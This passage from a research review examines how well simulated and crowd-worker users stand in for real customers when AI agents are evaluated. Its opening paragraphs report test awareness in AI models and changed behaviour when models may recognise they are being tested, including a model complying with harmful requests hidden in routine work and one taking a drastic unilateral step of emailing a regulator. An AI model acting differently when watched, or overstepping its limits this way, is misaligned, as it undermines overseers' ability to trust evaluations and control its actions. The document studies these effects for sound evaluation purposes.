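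Comparing realistic and unrealistic audits doesn't easily settle the question, because making a scenario more realistic also changes it in other ways. In the audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, concerning behaviour rose with realism for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. They traced much of this to the requests. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that an ordinary audit stated openly, but went along with similar ones buried in routine work. GPT-5.5 had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in a situation that the realistic versions no longer created. Both changes could have happened without the models recognising that the user was simulated. In the audits by Kissane and colleagues, the hacking rate didn't change significantly despite a large gain in realism.

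In simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still could. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found stated awareness in up to 50.6% of its own samples from Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour there weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

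None of this evidence shows whether a customer-service agent completes more returns when it recognises that Nora is simulated. Test awareness might affect success rates less than safety results, because an agent that is already trying to complete the task has less to change. Test awareness is more likely to affect a policy check, such as whether the agent waits for an explicit yes.

### Would human-played users look more real?

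Replacing simulated users with people would remove some of the cues, since a crowd worker's fragments and typing errors don't read like a language model's prose and people seldom follow a tidy plot. But a worker playing Nora still has an invented name, an order in a test database and a goal that someone else wrote, so the tested model could recognise the shop as staged. GPT-5.2 also misclassified some real ChatGPT conversations as tests, largely ones in which people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. A participant working through an assigned task may look much the same.

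If GPT-5.2 treated every τ-bench conversation as a test, whether the user was a human participant or simulated, its behaviour could shift equally in both groups. The measured gap in success rates between the groups would then be accurate, but both rates would differ from those in a real shop. Detecting this shift would require conversations with real customers.

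## How close are human-played users to people with real needs?

The τ-bench studies that compare simulated users with people use crowd workers playing customers. A simulator could match these workers perfectly and still mislead a shop if real customers behave differently.

### What role-play changes

A real customer in Nora's position has a kettle she doesn't want, knows which card she paid with, and will notice next week if the refund hasn't arrived. A worker playing Nora reads the details of the return from a panel beside the chat window, and can copy the panel's wording or overlook a line. A real customer may misunderstand the shop's rules, but not her own wishes. The worker loses nothing if the lamp is left out of the return, and usually earns the same for a hasty conversation as for a careful one, so finishing early raises the hourly rate. The worker also decides when the task is over,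 and no participant in the Prolific study came back a week later to complain, as a customer with a missing refund might.

These pressures can raise or lower the success rate. A worker in a hurry may approve the wrong item, which the database check counts against the chatbot. But a worker paid to sit through the conversation may tolerate delays that would make a customer leave.

The test software can also make conversations differ from real ones. Zhou and colleagues showed participants the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool steps, which shops rarely display, and some participants said this made replies seem wordy.

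De Vries and colleagues give an example of testers working with the wrong people. Researchers collected a large set of questions about photographs, partly to help blind people, but the questions came from sighted workers told to "stump this smart robot". A later project, VizWiz, collected photographs and questions from blind people. Their questions were often conversational and sometimes incomplete, 21% required reading text in the picture, and many could not be answered because the photograph was too poor. Systems built for the sighted workers' questions struggled with those from blind people.

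Scripts also narrow a conversation. In MultiWOZ, a collection of booking dialogues, the instructions often specified what the user should accept if the first choice wasn't available, so a search for a hotel never took more than two attempts. Some τ-bench instructions set out a longer series of fallbacks. In one task described in *Lost in Simulation*, a customer has $1,131 of credit left and an order of more than $1,160. The script has the customer try splitting the payment, then cancelling the most expensive item, then switching everything to the cheapest options, and finally cancelling the order. A real customer would probably work some of this out during the conversation, and might settle for something that isn't on the list.

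### Recruited and real callers to a bus line

An early direct test used Let's Go, a telephone system that gave Pittsburgh bus times to anyone who rang the transport authority's customer service line at night, after its staff had gone home. This gave researchers a steady supply of callers who needed a bus. Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, compared 200 of these calls with 102 calls by 39 people recruited at the University of Pittsburgh. The recruits came to a laboratory, practised for two minutes and made a separate call for each of three assigned trips. The trips were shown as maps and pictures so that the recruits couldn't copy any wording.

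The system completed the task in 80.7% of the recruits' calls and 67% of the real callers' calls, a larger difference than chance would usually produce with this many calls. Recruits spoke more words per turn and took more turns per call, which Ai and colleagues took as a sign that they were more patient and tried harder. Real callers interrupted more, asked for help more and used the telephone keypad more.

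Some of the gap comes from call conditions rather than acting, because the recruits used a landline in a quiet room. In 20% of the real calls, the caller's first turn was only background noise, compared with 2% for recruits. Typed chat would remove that difference. But noise can't explain why most real callers opened with a bus route number while recruits often began with a place. Many real callers already knew their bus and wanted the time. The researchers had assumed people would ask how to get somewhere, and they wrote the recruits' task descriptions accordingly.

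### A ranking that changed with real callers

Several research groups later entered systems in a competition on the same bus line. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, reports how three systems did in a controlled test with assigned trips and then over 14 days each with real callers.

| System | Completed, controlled test | Completed, real callers | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
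| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 24.8 |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 2.7 |

The controlled figures come from only 75 to 91 calls per system, so the drops for Systems 1 and 4 could be due to chance, but System 3's drop is nearly six times its standard error. A team that relied on the controlled test would have deployed System 3, which scored seven points below System 4 with the public. As with simulators, tests with human-played users preserve a ranking only if their errors are similar for every system, and here the errors differed.

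The callers in the controlled test were mostly dialogue researchers. They dealt easily with System 3, which rarely asked for confirmation and had the shortest calls. With real callers, the word error rate rose from 27.9% to 42.5% for System 3 and from 27.5% to 35.7% for System 4, which asked for one piece of information at a time. Black and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have depended less than real callers on how a system prompted them.

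The controlled test also almost entirely missed false refusals, in which a system wrongly says it has no bus to offer. Systems 3 and 4 told the researchers 19 times that they had no bus, and were right every time. When they told real callers this, they were wrong about 60% of the time. False refusals made up about 18% of System 3's calls from the public.

Most of these errors probably began with speech recognition, so the size of the gap doesn't apply to people typing to a modern chatbot. Neither of the τ-bench studies with human participants included real customers, so they can't show whether role-play makes today's agents look better or worse. Simulators differ in style from real users in recorded chats in much the same way as they differ from role-players, which is some reassurance about role-players' style. There is no equivalent check for success rates.

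### Realistic customers or careless actors?

*Lost in Simulation* reports that the user was responsible for 62.2% of the failed conversations with people that the researchers labelled. They attribute this to people's natural ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance. That is plausible, since real customers skim, approve things they haven't read and forget some of what they came for. If so, a test should bring out these failures, and a simulator that rarely causes them makes the test too easy for the agent.

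The same failures could also come from workers who didn't read their instructions properly. Each participant did four tasks in a row, and the researchers don't mention screening sessions for careless role-play. A "user error" in this test also includes any departure from the written instructions. The participant who accepted cheaper earbuds from outside the original order failed the task, but a real customer who did the same might be happy with the cheaper pair.

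It matters a great deal which explanation is right. The agent succeeded with 45.2% of US participants and 50.0% of simulated users. Suppose a quarter of the failures blamed on users were slips that a customer with a real need wouldn't have made, and that those conversations would otherwise have succeeded. If the labelled failures are typical, the agent's success rate with people would rise to

45.2 + 54.8 × (0.25 × 0.622) ≈ 53.7%,

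and the simulator would be making the agent look slightly worse than it is instead of slightly better.

A shop could settle the question by labelling failures in its own customers' conversations the same way and comparing the share that users caused. It would need to ask customers what they wanted, because its logs contain no instructions to check against. Researchers without such access could randomly promise half of their participants a bonus for a correct result. If the bonus removed most of the user-caused failures, carelessness would be the more likely explanation. A short quiz on the instructions after each conversation would also help separate participants who misread the task from those the chatbot confused. A more expensive design would give participants money to buy something from a real shop and let them return it.

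Comparing the 62.2% with the 21% in the Prolific study can't settle it, because the two sets of labels assign blame differently.

### What a quality filter does to the baseline

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 score each session from 0 to 100 and kept those that scored at least 80. They prompted it to judge whether the participant had followed the task with reasonable effort, played the character naturally, avoided inventing facts and answered the survey thoughtfully.

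On the 51 sessions that one of the researchers also graded, the researcher and GPT-5 agreed on 43, or 84.3%. Two graders who passed sessions at random, at the same rates as these two, would have agreed on 61.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the graders covered:

κ = (0.843 − 0.617) ÷ (1 − 0.617) ≈ 0.59.

This counts as moderate agreement. GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 sessions that the researcher had passed, and these made up most of the disagreements. If GPT-5 did the same throughout the study, the reported human success rate of 63.6% leaves out 15% of the acceptable sessions. The rate for all acceptable sessions would then be between about 54%, if every omitted session had failed, and about 69%, if every one had succeeded.

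The true figure is probably nearer the lower end of that range. A participant who forgets to mention the lamp gets a poor score for following the task and also tends to fail it, so such a filter is likely to remove more failures than successes. That would raise the human baseline and make simulators look closer to people than they are. But if the rejected participants were merely careless, removing them was right. Reporting the success rate before and after filtering would show how much it changes the human baseline.

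The filter could also affect the survey results. GPT-5 judged whether each participant's answers reflected the conversation, so it may have rejected some people because their answers differed from its own assessment. This would bring the remaining human ratings closer to those of a language model, so the large gap between people's and GPT-5.1's ratings may be an underestimate.

Other studies screen participants differently. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how chatbots should phrase feedback, asked people on Prolific to imagine being the person in a scenario. It excluded 10 of 168 (6%) for ignoring the scenario or giving poor answers, whereas GPT-5 rejected 29% of the sessions in the calibration sample. Two studies can therefore report different success rates with people because one screened its participants more strictly.

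### Who takes part

Recruiting has improved since the bus experiments. Of the 15 studies that Ai and colleagues reviewed in 2007, most had used students or colleagues, and only one had recruited likely users through a market research company. Zhou and colleagues' participants were aged 18 to 80, but they all lived in the United States, 89% spoke mainly English, and they had signed up to a site where people do studies for money. *Polite But Boring?* accepted only people with more than 250 previous submissions and an approval rate above 97%. Such people are good at following instructions, which is useful in a study but possibly makes them unlike typical customers.

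Some human tests are also very small. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) tested customer-service chatbots that ask customers for extra information, using six people who each talked to every chatbot five times. The paper calls this number established practice in the field. With thirty conversations per chatbot, the success rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, or more if the six people differ much from one another.

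Logs of real conversations are also biased. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who ask chatbots subjective personal questions, notes that WildChat over-represents heavy users and has no demographic data. A simulator that matches WildChat may therefore behave more like a heavy user than a first-time visitor to a shop. The study also collected chat histories from volunteers, but only from people who had at least 50 conversations and were willing to upload them.

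### Participants who let a chatbot answer

Text from a human-played user may come from a chatbot. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected participants of using AI if they copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using it. These signs appeared for 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, though the researchers could not confirm who had used a chatbot.

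Simple countermeasures worked only partly. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, none showed signs of using it, but the drop from four people to none could be chance. On Mechanical Turk they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot. Also, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

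These figures come from surveys and may not hold for live conversations. A worker who pastes an agent's message into ChatGPT and sends back the reply has become a simulated user. If a language model had written the user's messages in 8% of the conversations in the Prolific study, the success rate would have changed by only about one point, even if the model behaved like the most successful simulator. The style results would change more. If the model were as polite as GPT-4o, about 12% of the messages people wrote themselves would be polite, instead of the reported 15.3%. If workers on Mechanical Turk, where *SimulatorArena* also recruited, used language models at a rate anywhere near 83.7%, there would be no human baseline.

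Filtering by writing style would be a poor way to remove AI-written answers, because a study that removes everyone who writes like a language model, and then reports that people don't write like language models, has partly produced its own result. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers. Of those, 28 named an AI-like style as a sign, and 28 named unusually fast completion. Speed is also unreliable, since Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users had a median time of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others (a difference that could be chance). Keystroke and paste records are a better basis for filtering, because they don't depend on how polite or fluent the person is.

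### Would actors or professionals do better?

Trained actors would read the instructions carefully and be unlikely to paste in a chatbot's words. Medical schools already hire actors to play patients for students to practise on. But an actor still doesn't have the illness or the kettle in the scenario, and training makes performances more uniform, so the test captures less of the variety it is meant to capture. Experts in the technology are a worse choice. The dialogue researchers who tested the bus systems were careful and cooperative, but they ranked the wrong system first.

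Fitting the task more closely to the participant's own life seems more promising. Wang and colleagues had each person fill in a truthful profile before starting, and let them ask for a different task if theirs seemed unrealistic or didn't fit their experience. This helps with travel plans and recipes, where anyone can have a genuine preference. It is harder with refunds, because few people want one on the day of the test. De Vries and colleagues accept that collecting large datasets from real users is expensive, and recommend starting with small ones used only for testing.

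### Why not rerun real conversations?

Recorded chats can't show how people would have responded to a system they haven't used, as Balog and Zhai point out. If a company replaces role-play by sending customers' recorded messages to its new system, a message stops making sense once the system asks a different question.

The problem grows with the length of the conversation. If each reply has a probability d of differing enough to make the next recorded message unsuitable, a conversation with n user messages survives intact with probability

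(1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹.

The real conversations in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* average seven user messages. Even if only one reply in five differed enough from the original that the user's next recorded message no longer fit, about 26% of seven-message conversations would remain usable. These would be the ones in which the new system behaved most like the old one, so the test would provide little information about the conversations that the change affected most.

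Logs also seldom record what the person wanted or whether they got it, so there is usually no reference for scoring. And they contain only the requests that people thought worth making to the old system.

Recorded conversations can still serve as a standard of comparison. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares them with new simulated conversations on the same tasks, and a company can do the same with its own logs. The method would work equally well with paid participants instead of the simulator, and the difference between their conversations and the real ones would directly measure the effect of role-play. Each task summary would still have to come from what the real user wrote, so it would omit anything the user wanted but never mentioned.

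## Do more lifelike simulators give more accurate results?

Making simulated users more lifelike doesn't reliably bring the tested system's success rate closer to its rate with people. Simulated users write more politely than people and reveal more information, so researchers have added instructions about character and style, copied the habits of particular real users, and trained models on real users' messages. All of these methods can make the messages look more human, but some move the success rate much further from the rate with people.

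### Persona prompts

A persona prompt gives the simulated user a character, style or background. Zhou and colleagues tried one in the Prolific study. It made the simulator less polite, which was closer to how people behave, but the simulator's User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because it became less like people in other ways that outweighed the gain.

Models also tend to exaggerate. Many τ-bench tasks describe the customer's mood as well as the request, and *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared how six simulators handled this. When a task described the customer as extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them.

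The researchers then reran the benchmark, giving the simulators only the facts of each request and no instructions about behaviour. Averaged over the six simulators, the agent (GPT-4.1) succeeded on 68.4% of retail tasks, up from 61.4%, and the rate rose with every simulator. On airline tasks the average hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the instructions about behaviour had made the retail test artificially hard. But they had no results from people using the same agent, so it isn't clear which figure is closer to the agent's success rate with real users.

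Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, had a computer search for good personas instead of writing them by hand. Their method, Persona Policies (PPol), starts with a short program that writes several personas for a task. Each persona becomes an extra block in the simulator's prompt and leaves the goal unchanged. Simulated users with these personas talk to an agent, and the method reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message and how early the user gives identifying details. These follow the same four groups of features as the User-Sim Index. The program's score is

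score = λ × P(human) + (1 − λ) × coverage.

P(human) is the average probability of "human" assigned by a classifier trained to distinguish real customers from the plain simulator. Coverage is high when every real customer has a similar simulated one and every simulated customer has a similar real one. λ sets the balance between P(human) and coverage. A language model reads the best and worst conversations and suggests changes, the program is edited, and the cycle repeats up to 70 times.

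The search began with general traits such as terseness and skepticism and ended with concrete instructions, for example to leave the order number out of the opening message or answer only one requested field at a time. Sixteen people then read 87 retail conversations and judged whether a human had written the customer's side. They answered "human" 80.4% of the time for PPol, 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the plain simulator.

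### Profiles from real conversations

Zhu, Tan and colleagues based their personas on WildChat users. GPT-4o read each user's messages and wrote up to 15 commands, each with examples from those messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, and it comes with two sentences in which the person did so. The examples show the simulator how far to take a habit, because a command alone can lead it to exaggerate. Testers can add any of the resulting 7,275 profiles to a simulator's prompt.

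To test the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4o play the users in 600 WildChat conversations, with and without a profile. GPT-4o also judged whether each simulated conversation matched the real one in five respects. With profiles, the match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched in about 93% of cases with or without a profile, while the average over the other four respects, which concern manner and pace, rose from 6.9% to 33.3%.

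As with *SimulatorArena*'s profiles, some of this gain may come from information leaking from the test conversations. The researchers removed examples taken from the conversation being tested but kept the commands, and only 70 of the 600 profiles came entirely from other conversations.

The researchers also added randomly chosen profiles to the τ-bench customers. The agent's average success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, though the effect ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, depending on the simulator and domain. They describe the profiles as a realistic stress test, but the failures they print suggest that the agent sometimes failed because the simulator misrepresented what the customer wanted. In one airline task, where the customer wants to cancel two reservations, a simulator with a terse profile told the agent to cancel the reservations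 "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. In another task, the customer is supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a simulator with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel the first time the agent asked.

A real customer who writes tersely still knows which two bookings she wants to cancel. In these cases the simulator seems to have followed the style at the expense of the task, which may make the test harder without making it more lifelike.

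### Training on users' messages

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduced UserLM-8B, which earlier sections described as realistic in some ways and unreliable in others. Language models normally learn to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but UserLM-8B learned to write the user's side from about 344,000 WildChat conversations.

For each conversation, GPT-4o first wrote a one-line summary of what the user wanted, without the details. The simulator then learned to produce the user's opening message from the summary, each later message from the summary and the conversation so far, and an end marker after the assistant's last reply. The summary has to be vague because a model given all the details simply repeats them. Training worked better when it started from a version of Llama 3 without post-training than from one already trained as an assistant.

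The researchers measured realism partly by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts real users' words:

perplexity = exp[−(1 ÷ N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)],

where xᵢ is the i-th token and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time. On a collection of conversations that played no part in its training, UserLM-8B scored 7.4, and the best existing model in the comparison scored 20.8.

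UserLM-8B also stayed in the user role more often than GPT-4o. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, supplied an answer in about 61% of cases, as an assistant would, compared with 6% for UserLM-8B.

Naous and colleagues then tested GPT-4o as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They present the lower score as more realistic, but they had no scores from people on these tasks, and part of the drop may come from UserLM-8B's errors. UserLM-8B conveyed about 76% of the information in a task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't meet a requirement that the user never mentions. UserLM-8B also added demands that weren't in the task, such as a particular function name,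 far more often than GPT-4o did. As described earlier, the simulator also caused many of the failures on τ-bench.

### How CUE works

Kantharuban and Mueller compared these methods with one another and with their own, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, here how a person behaved in one conversation. They built CUE in five steps.

1. They collected about 170,000 English conversations, including customer service, negotiations and chats with language models. At selected points in each conversation, four language models wrote what they would have said in the person's place.
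2. GPT-5.4 Mini compared the person's messages with these replies and with conversations by five other people. It then wrote up to 15 commands, five about how the person differed from simulators, five about how they differed from other people and five about writing style. Automatic filters rejected sets of commands that mentioned products, addresses or other details of the task.
3. They trained an encoder, a network that turns the user's messages, read alongside the assistant's, into 1,024 numbers. Training pushed it to give nearly the same numbers when the links, figures or quotations in a conversation changed, so that the numbers would describe the person's manner more than the task.
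4. They trained a decoder, a small language model, to turn the numbers back into commands.
5. To run a test, the software adds the decoder's commands and eight examples from similar training conversations to the benchmark's usual prompt. Any language model can then play the customer without further training.

Suppose a participant who played Nora answered only one question at a time. A replay would encode that conversation and give the new simulated Nora a command such as "If the agent asks for several details, give only one." CUE can also invent customers using a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until the result resembles the embedding of a real conversation.

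The training data included how people behaved but not whether their tasks succeeded, so "calibrated" in the name describes the researchers' aim. They had to test separately whether the method achieved it.

### Where realism and accuracy part

The researchers compared the methods on their reruns of the Prolific conversations, in which people had succeeded 61% of the time.

| Model that played the customer | Plain prompt | RealUserSim | PPol | CUE |
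|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 40% | 29% | 27% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 70% | 50% | 39% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 18% | 16% | 26% |
| Average distance from 61% | 17 points | 29 points | 34 points | 19 points |

With Gemini, PPol scored 0.89 on one measure of naturalness, CUE 0.57 and RealUserSim 0.28. But PPol's success rate was 34 points away from the human rate, compared with 21 for the plain simulator and 12 for CUE. With the other two models too, PPol had the highest naturalness score of the three methods that add a persona, and the success rate furthest from people's.

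The naturalness measure favours PPol because it uses the same 19 features that PPol's search tries to match. The measure's classifier was also trained only to tell people from the plain simulator, so it may classify any unusual behaviour as human. But PPol also did well on a more independent test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 read a real and a simulated conversation and had to pick the human. Claude's choices were 38 points from chance with plain Gemini, 17 with PPol and 14 with CUE.

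PPol's low success rates seem to come from simulated customers who failed to carry out their instructions. By the paper's labels, the customer caused 88% of the failures when Gemini used PPol, compared with 21% when people played the customer. Without the failures that weren't the agent's fault, the agent's success rate with Gemini using PPol was 72%, close to the 75% with people. The same calculation gives only 30% for PPol with Llama, so the correction doesn't close the gap for every simulator.

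CUE's improvement with Gemini has a similar explanation. On the corrected measure, the agent scored 84% with the plain simulator and 85% with CUE, so CUE's rise from 40% to 73% came almost entirely from fewer failures that weren't the agent's fault. CUE is therefore a more usable simulator, but these results don't show that its simulated customers challenged the agent the way people do.

CUE also didn't beat the plain simulator overall. It was closer to the human rate with Gemini, equally close with GPT-5.4 Mini and further away with Llama, and slightly further away on average. It reproduced which conversations succeeded somewhat better with Gemini (an F1 score of 0.62 against 0.56), about equally well with GPT-5.4 Mini and less well with Llama. Kantharuban and Mueller, who developed CUE, acknowledge that adding a more human-like persona doesn't necessarily make a better test.

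CUE was also tested, without retraining, on the writing tasks from *SimulatorArena*. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the user, the quality scores of the finished documents differed from those of the matching human conversations by an average of 2.21 points out of 10, compared with 5.80 for RealUserSim. Scores for two people given the same task differed by 0.85 to 1.48 points. CUE clearly improves on RealUserSim, another persona method, but the table doesn't include the plain simulator, which was the hardest to beat on τ-bench.

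### When lifelike simulators helped

A simulator that gives the wrong success rate can still be useful for training, because the assistant benefits from seeing the kinds of messages people write, even if the simulated users fail their tasks too often.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this directly. They trained copies of one small language model by reinforcement learning, each against a different simulated user, with two other language models scoring the conversations. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages, much like UserLM.

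They then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each turn.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the fine-tuned simulator, vs starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
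| Trained against the role-playing simulator, vs starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained against the fine-tuned simulator, vs against the role-playing one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Assistants trained with the role-playing simulator therefore showed no improvement that people noticed, while those trained with the more lifelike, fine-tuned simulator showed a modest but clear gain. On WildBench, an automatic benchmark of real users' requests, assistants trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the starting model in 55.4% of comparisons, compared with 61.3% for a simulator with persona prompts and 68.4% for the fine-tuned one. Larger models made the fine-tuned simulator more useful but not the role-playing one.

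The gain depends on the kind of task. On WildBench, the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator had its biggest advantage in creative writing and no significant advantage in maths or coding. WildBench may favour that simulator because it draws on WildChat, the source of the fine-tuning data. The human study doesn't have this problem, but it covered only writing.

Suh and colleagues also tested the trained assistants with simulators they hadn't been trained with, which shows how well each simulator measures an assistant. The language models that judged the training conversations scored the assistants out of 100.

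| Assistant | Tested with the role-playing simulator | Tested with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained against the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained against the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

The role-playing simulator gave the two trained assistants almost the same score, while the fine-tuned simulator scored the one people preferred nearly ten points higher. The more lifelike simulator therefore gave the more accurate comparison here. But both simulators showed a large improvement from practice with the role-player, 20 points on one and 12 on the other, and people saw no improvement. The assistants had learned to satisfy these particular judges, which may explain the discrepancy. The test conversations also covered many subjects besides writing.

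Chopra and colleagues report a similar benefit from PPol. They trained one customer-service agent on successful conversations with plain simulated users and another on a mixture that included PPol's users. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained with PPol succeeded 36.4% of the time and the other 29.5%. If the chats were split evenly, this 6.9-point difference has a standard error of about six points, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent trained with PPol also took fewer unwanted actions (10.2% against 18.6%), which is stronger evidence but still borderline.

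*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) offers the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can make a simulator's results more accurate. It turned 396 multiple-choice questions about maths, physics and moral reasoning into conversations. People from Prolific answered some questions alone and others with the help of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. They earned a fixed payment plus $0.10 for each correct answer.

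The chatbots' scores without a user poorly predicted how well people did with them. Question by question, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.45, while two samples of the same behaviour would have correlated at 0.88 or higher. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points without a user but by only five to nine points when people used the chatbots.

Fine-tuning a simulated user on part of these conversations raised its correlation with people's accuracy by 22 to 26 points (100 is a perfect correlation) on questions it had not trained on. This simulator had learned from people doing the same kind of task with the same two chatbots. UserLM learned from general chatbot conversations but had to play customers with detailed instructions, which may be why it did so badly on τ-bench. To get the benefit Chang and colleagues found, a shop would probably need to collect conversations with its own kind of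 customers first.

### Ten deliberate defects

If more realistic simulators don't always give more accurate results, testers need to know whether the usual measures of a simulator's quality would reveal a bad one. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues from UCLA and Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, tested this by deliberately breaking a simulator. They used real sessions in which people worked with an agent on projects such as web apps, games and designs.

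For each session, a model wrote a profile of the user's goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played the user with a new agent, starting from the real opening message and files and responding to whatever the agent produced. The researchers ran each replay once normally and once with a defect.

| Defect | What changed in the simulated user |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises its work |
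| Carried-over complaints | Stays critical because the real user disliked the first agent's work |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts |
| Early stop | Leaves before asking for corrections |
| Front-loading | States requirements at the start that would have come up later |
| Wrong goal | Pursues a plausible but different goal |
| Missing requirements | Loses the firm requirements in the profile |
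| Wrong persona | Writes in a contrasting style |
| Co-debugging | Diagnoses faults and suggests fixes |
| Language switch | Changes language after the opening message |

For each measure of simulator quality, they calculated the average drop in score:

d = average of [s(normal replay) − s(defective replay)].

A test suite counted as catching a defect if d was reliably above zero for at least one of its measures. The measures from *SimulatorArena* caught six of the ten defects, those from *VISTA* caught five, and those from SWE-Together, a test of coding agents, caught six. The behavioural index from the Prolific study caught none. All four suites missed favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

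Some measures even scored the defective users higher than the others. When every user in a group approved broken work, even *VISTA*'s best measure for this defect scored that group higher about 99% of the time. A user who accepts everything is consistent and cooperative, so a measure of consistency may well give it a high score. However, the researchers had to adapt the suites to sessions about building software and documents, and the Prolific index in particular might do better on the customer-service chats it came from.

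### Three levels of checking

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built an alternative that scores a simulator on three levels. The ranking score compares the order in which simulated and real users place a set of agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels the user's reactions, and each agent's satisfaction score is

(acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) ÷ (reactions + stops).

The population score compares groups of simulated and real users, for example on how often they report bugs, how long their messages are and how they react to the agent's errors. The individual score measures whether each replay keeps the original user's goal, requirements and manner. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so a high score on one level only partly makes up for a low score on another.

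This suite caught all ten defects. But the researchers who designed it also chose the defects and grouped them by the suite's own three levels, so a high score was likely. A test with defects that someone else chose would be more convincing.

The criterion was also lenient. The suite's best measure of single conversations scored the normal replay above the front-loaded one in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Its population measures did not detect early stopping, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real ones and cutting them short made them look more realistic. SWE-Together's measures detected this defect much more reliably.

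The suite also classifies individual conversations poorly. At a threshold that accepted only 5% of the defective replays, its best measure accepted 68% of real users' sessions but only 10% of the normal replays, so the suite separates people from simulators much better than it separates sound simulators from faulty ones.

The researchers then applied the suite to six simulators, using 351 real sessions and nine agents. Three of the simulators used the researchers' own profiles with different models.

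| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| *SimulatorArena*'s simulator | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profiles with GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profiles with GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's simulator | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led on all three levels. *SimulatorArena*'s simulator was best at ranking agents. Its τ of 0.67 means it put 30 of the 36 pairs in the same order as real users did. The Sonnet 5 simulator, which resembled real users more closely on both of the other levels, matched their order on 26. MIMESIS-9B, whose developers reported a very low calibration error on τ-bench, came last, perhaps because its training didn't prepare it for this kind of work.

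Across the six simulators, resembling real users as a group gave no indication of which simulators would rank agents correctly (the rank correlation between the population and ranking scores is about −0.06). The correlation between the individual and ranking scores is 0.49, which suggests that keeping to each user's goals may matter more. With only six simulators, though, neither correlation can be distinguished from chance.

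The replays also show how a convincing simulated user can spoil a comparison. One real user asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. In the replays, one agent delivered both images, while the other only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called each result "perfect". This praise hides the difference that a developer would want to find, and measuring tone or message length wouldn't reveal the problem.

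In another replay, the real user had chosen alternate history as the topic for a channel, and the simulated user chose internet mysteries. *VISTA*'s measure of goal consistency gave the replay the top score, while the new suite classified it as a major change of goal. It is debatable which is right, because the real user had no topic in mind at the start and chose one from the agent's suggestions. Deciding whether a replay is faithful requires judging which choices the user brought to the conversation and which arose from it.

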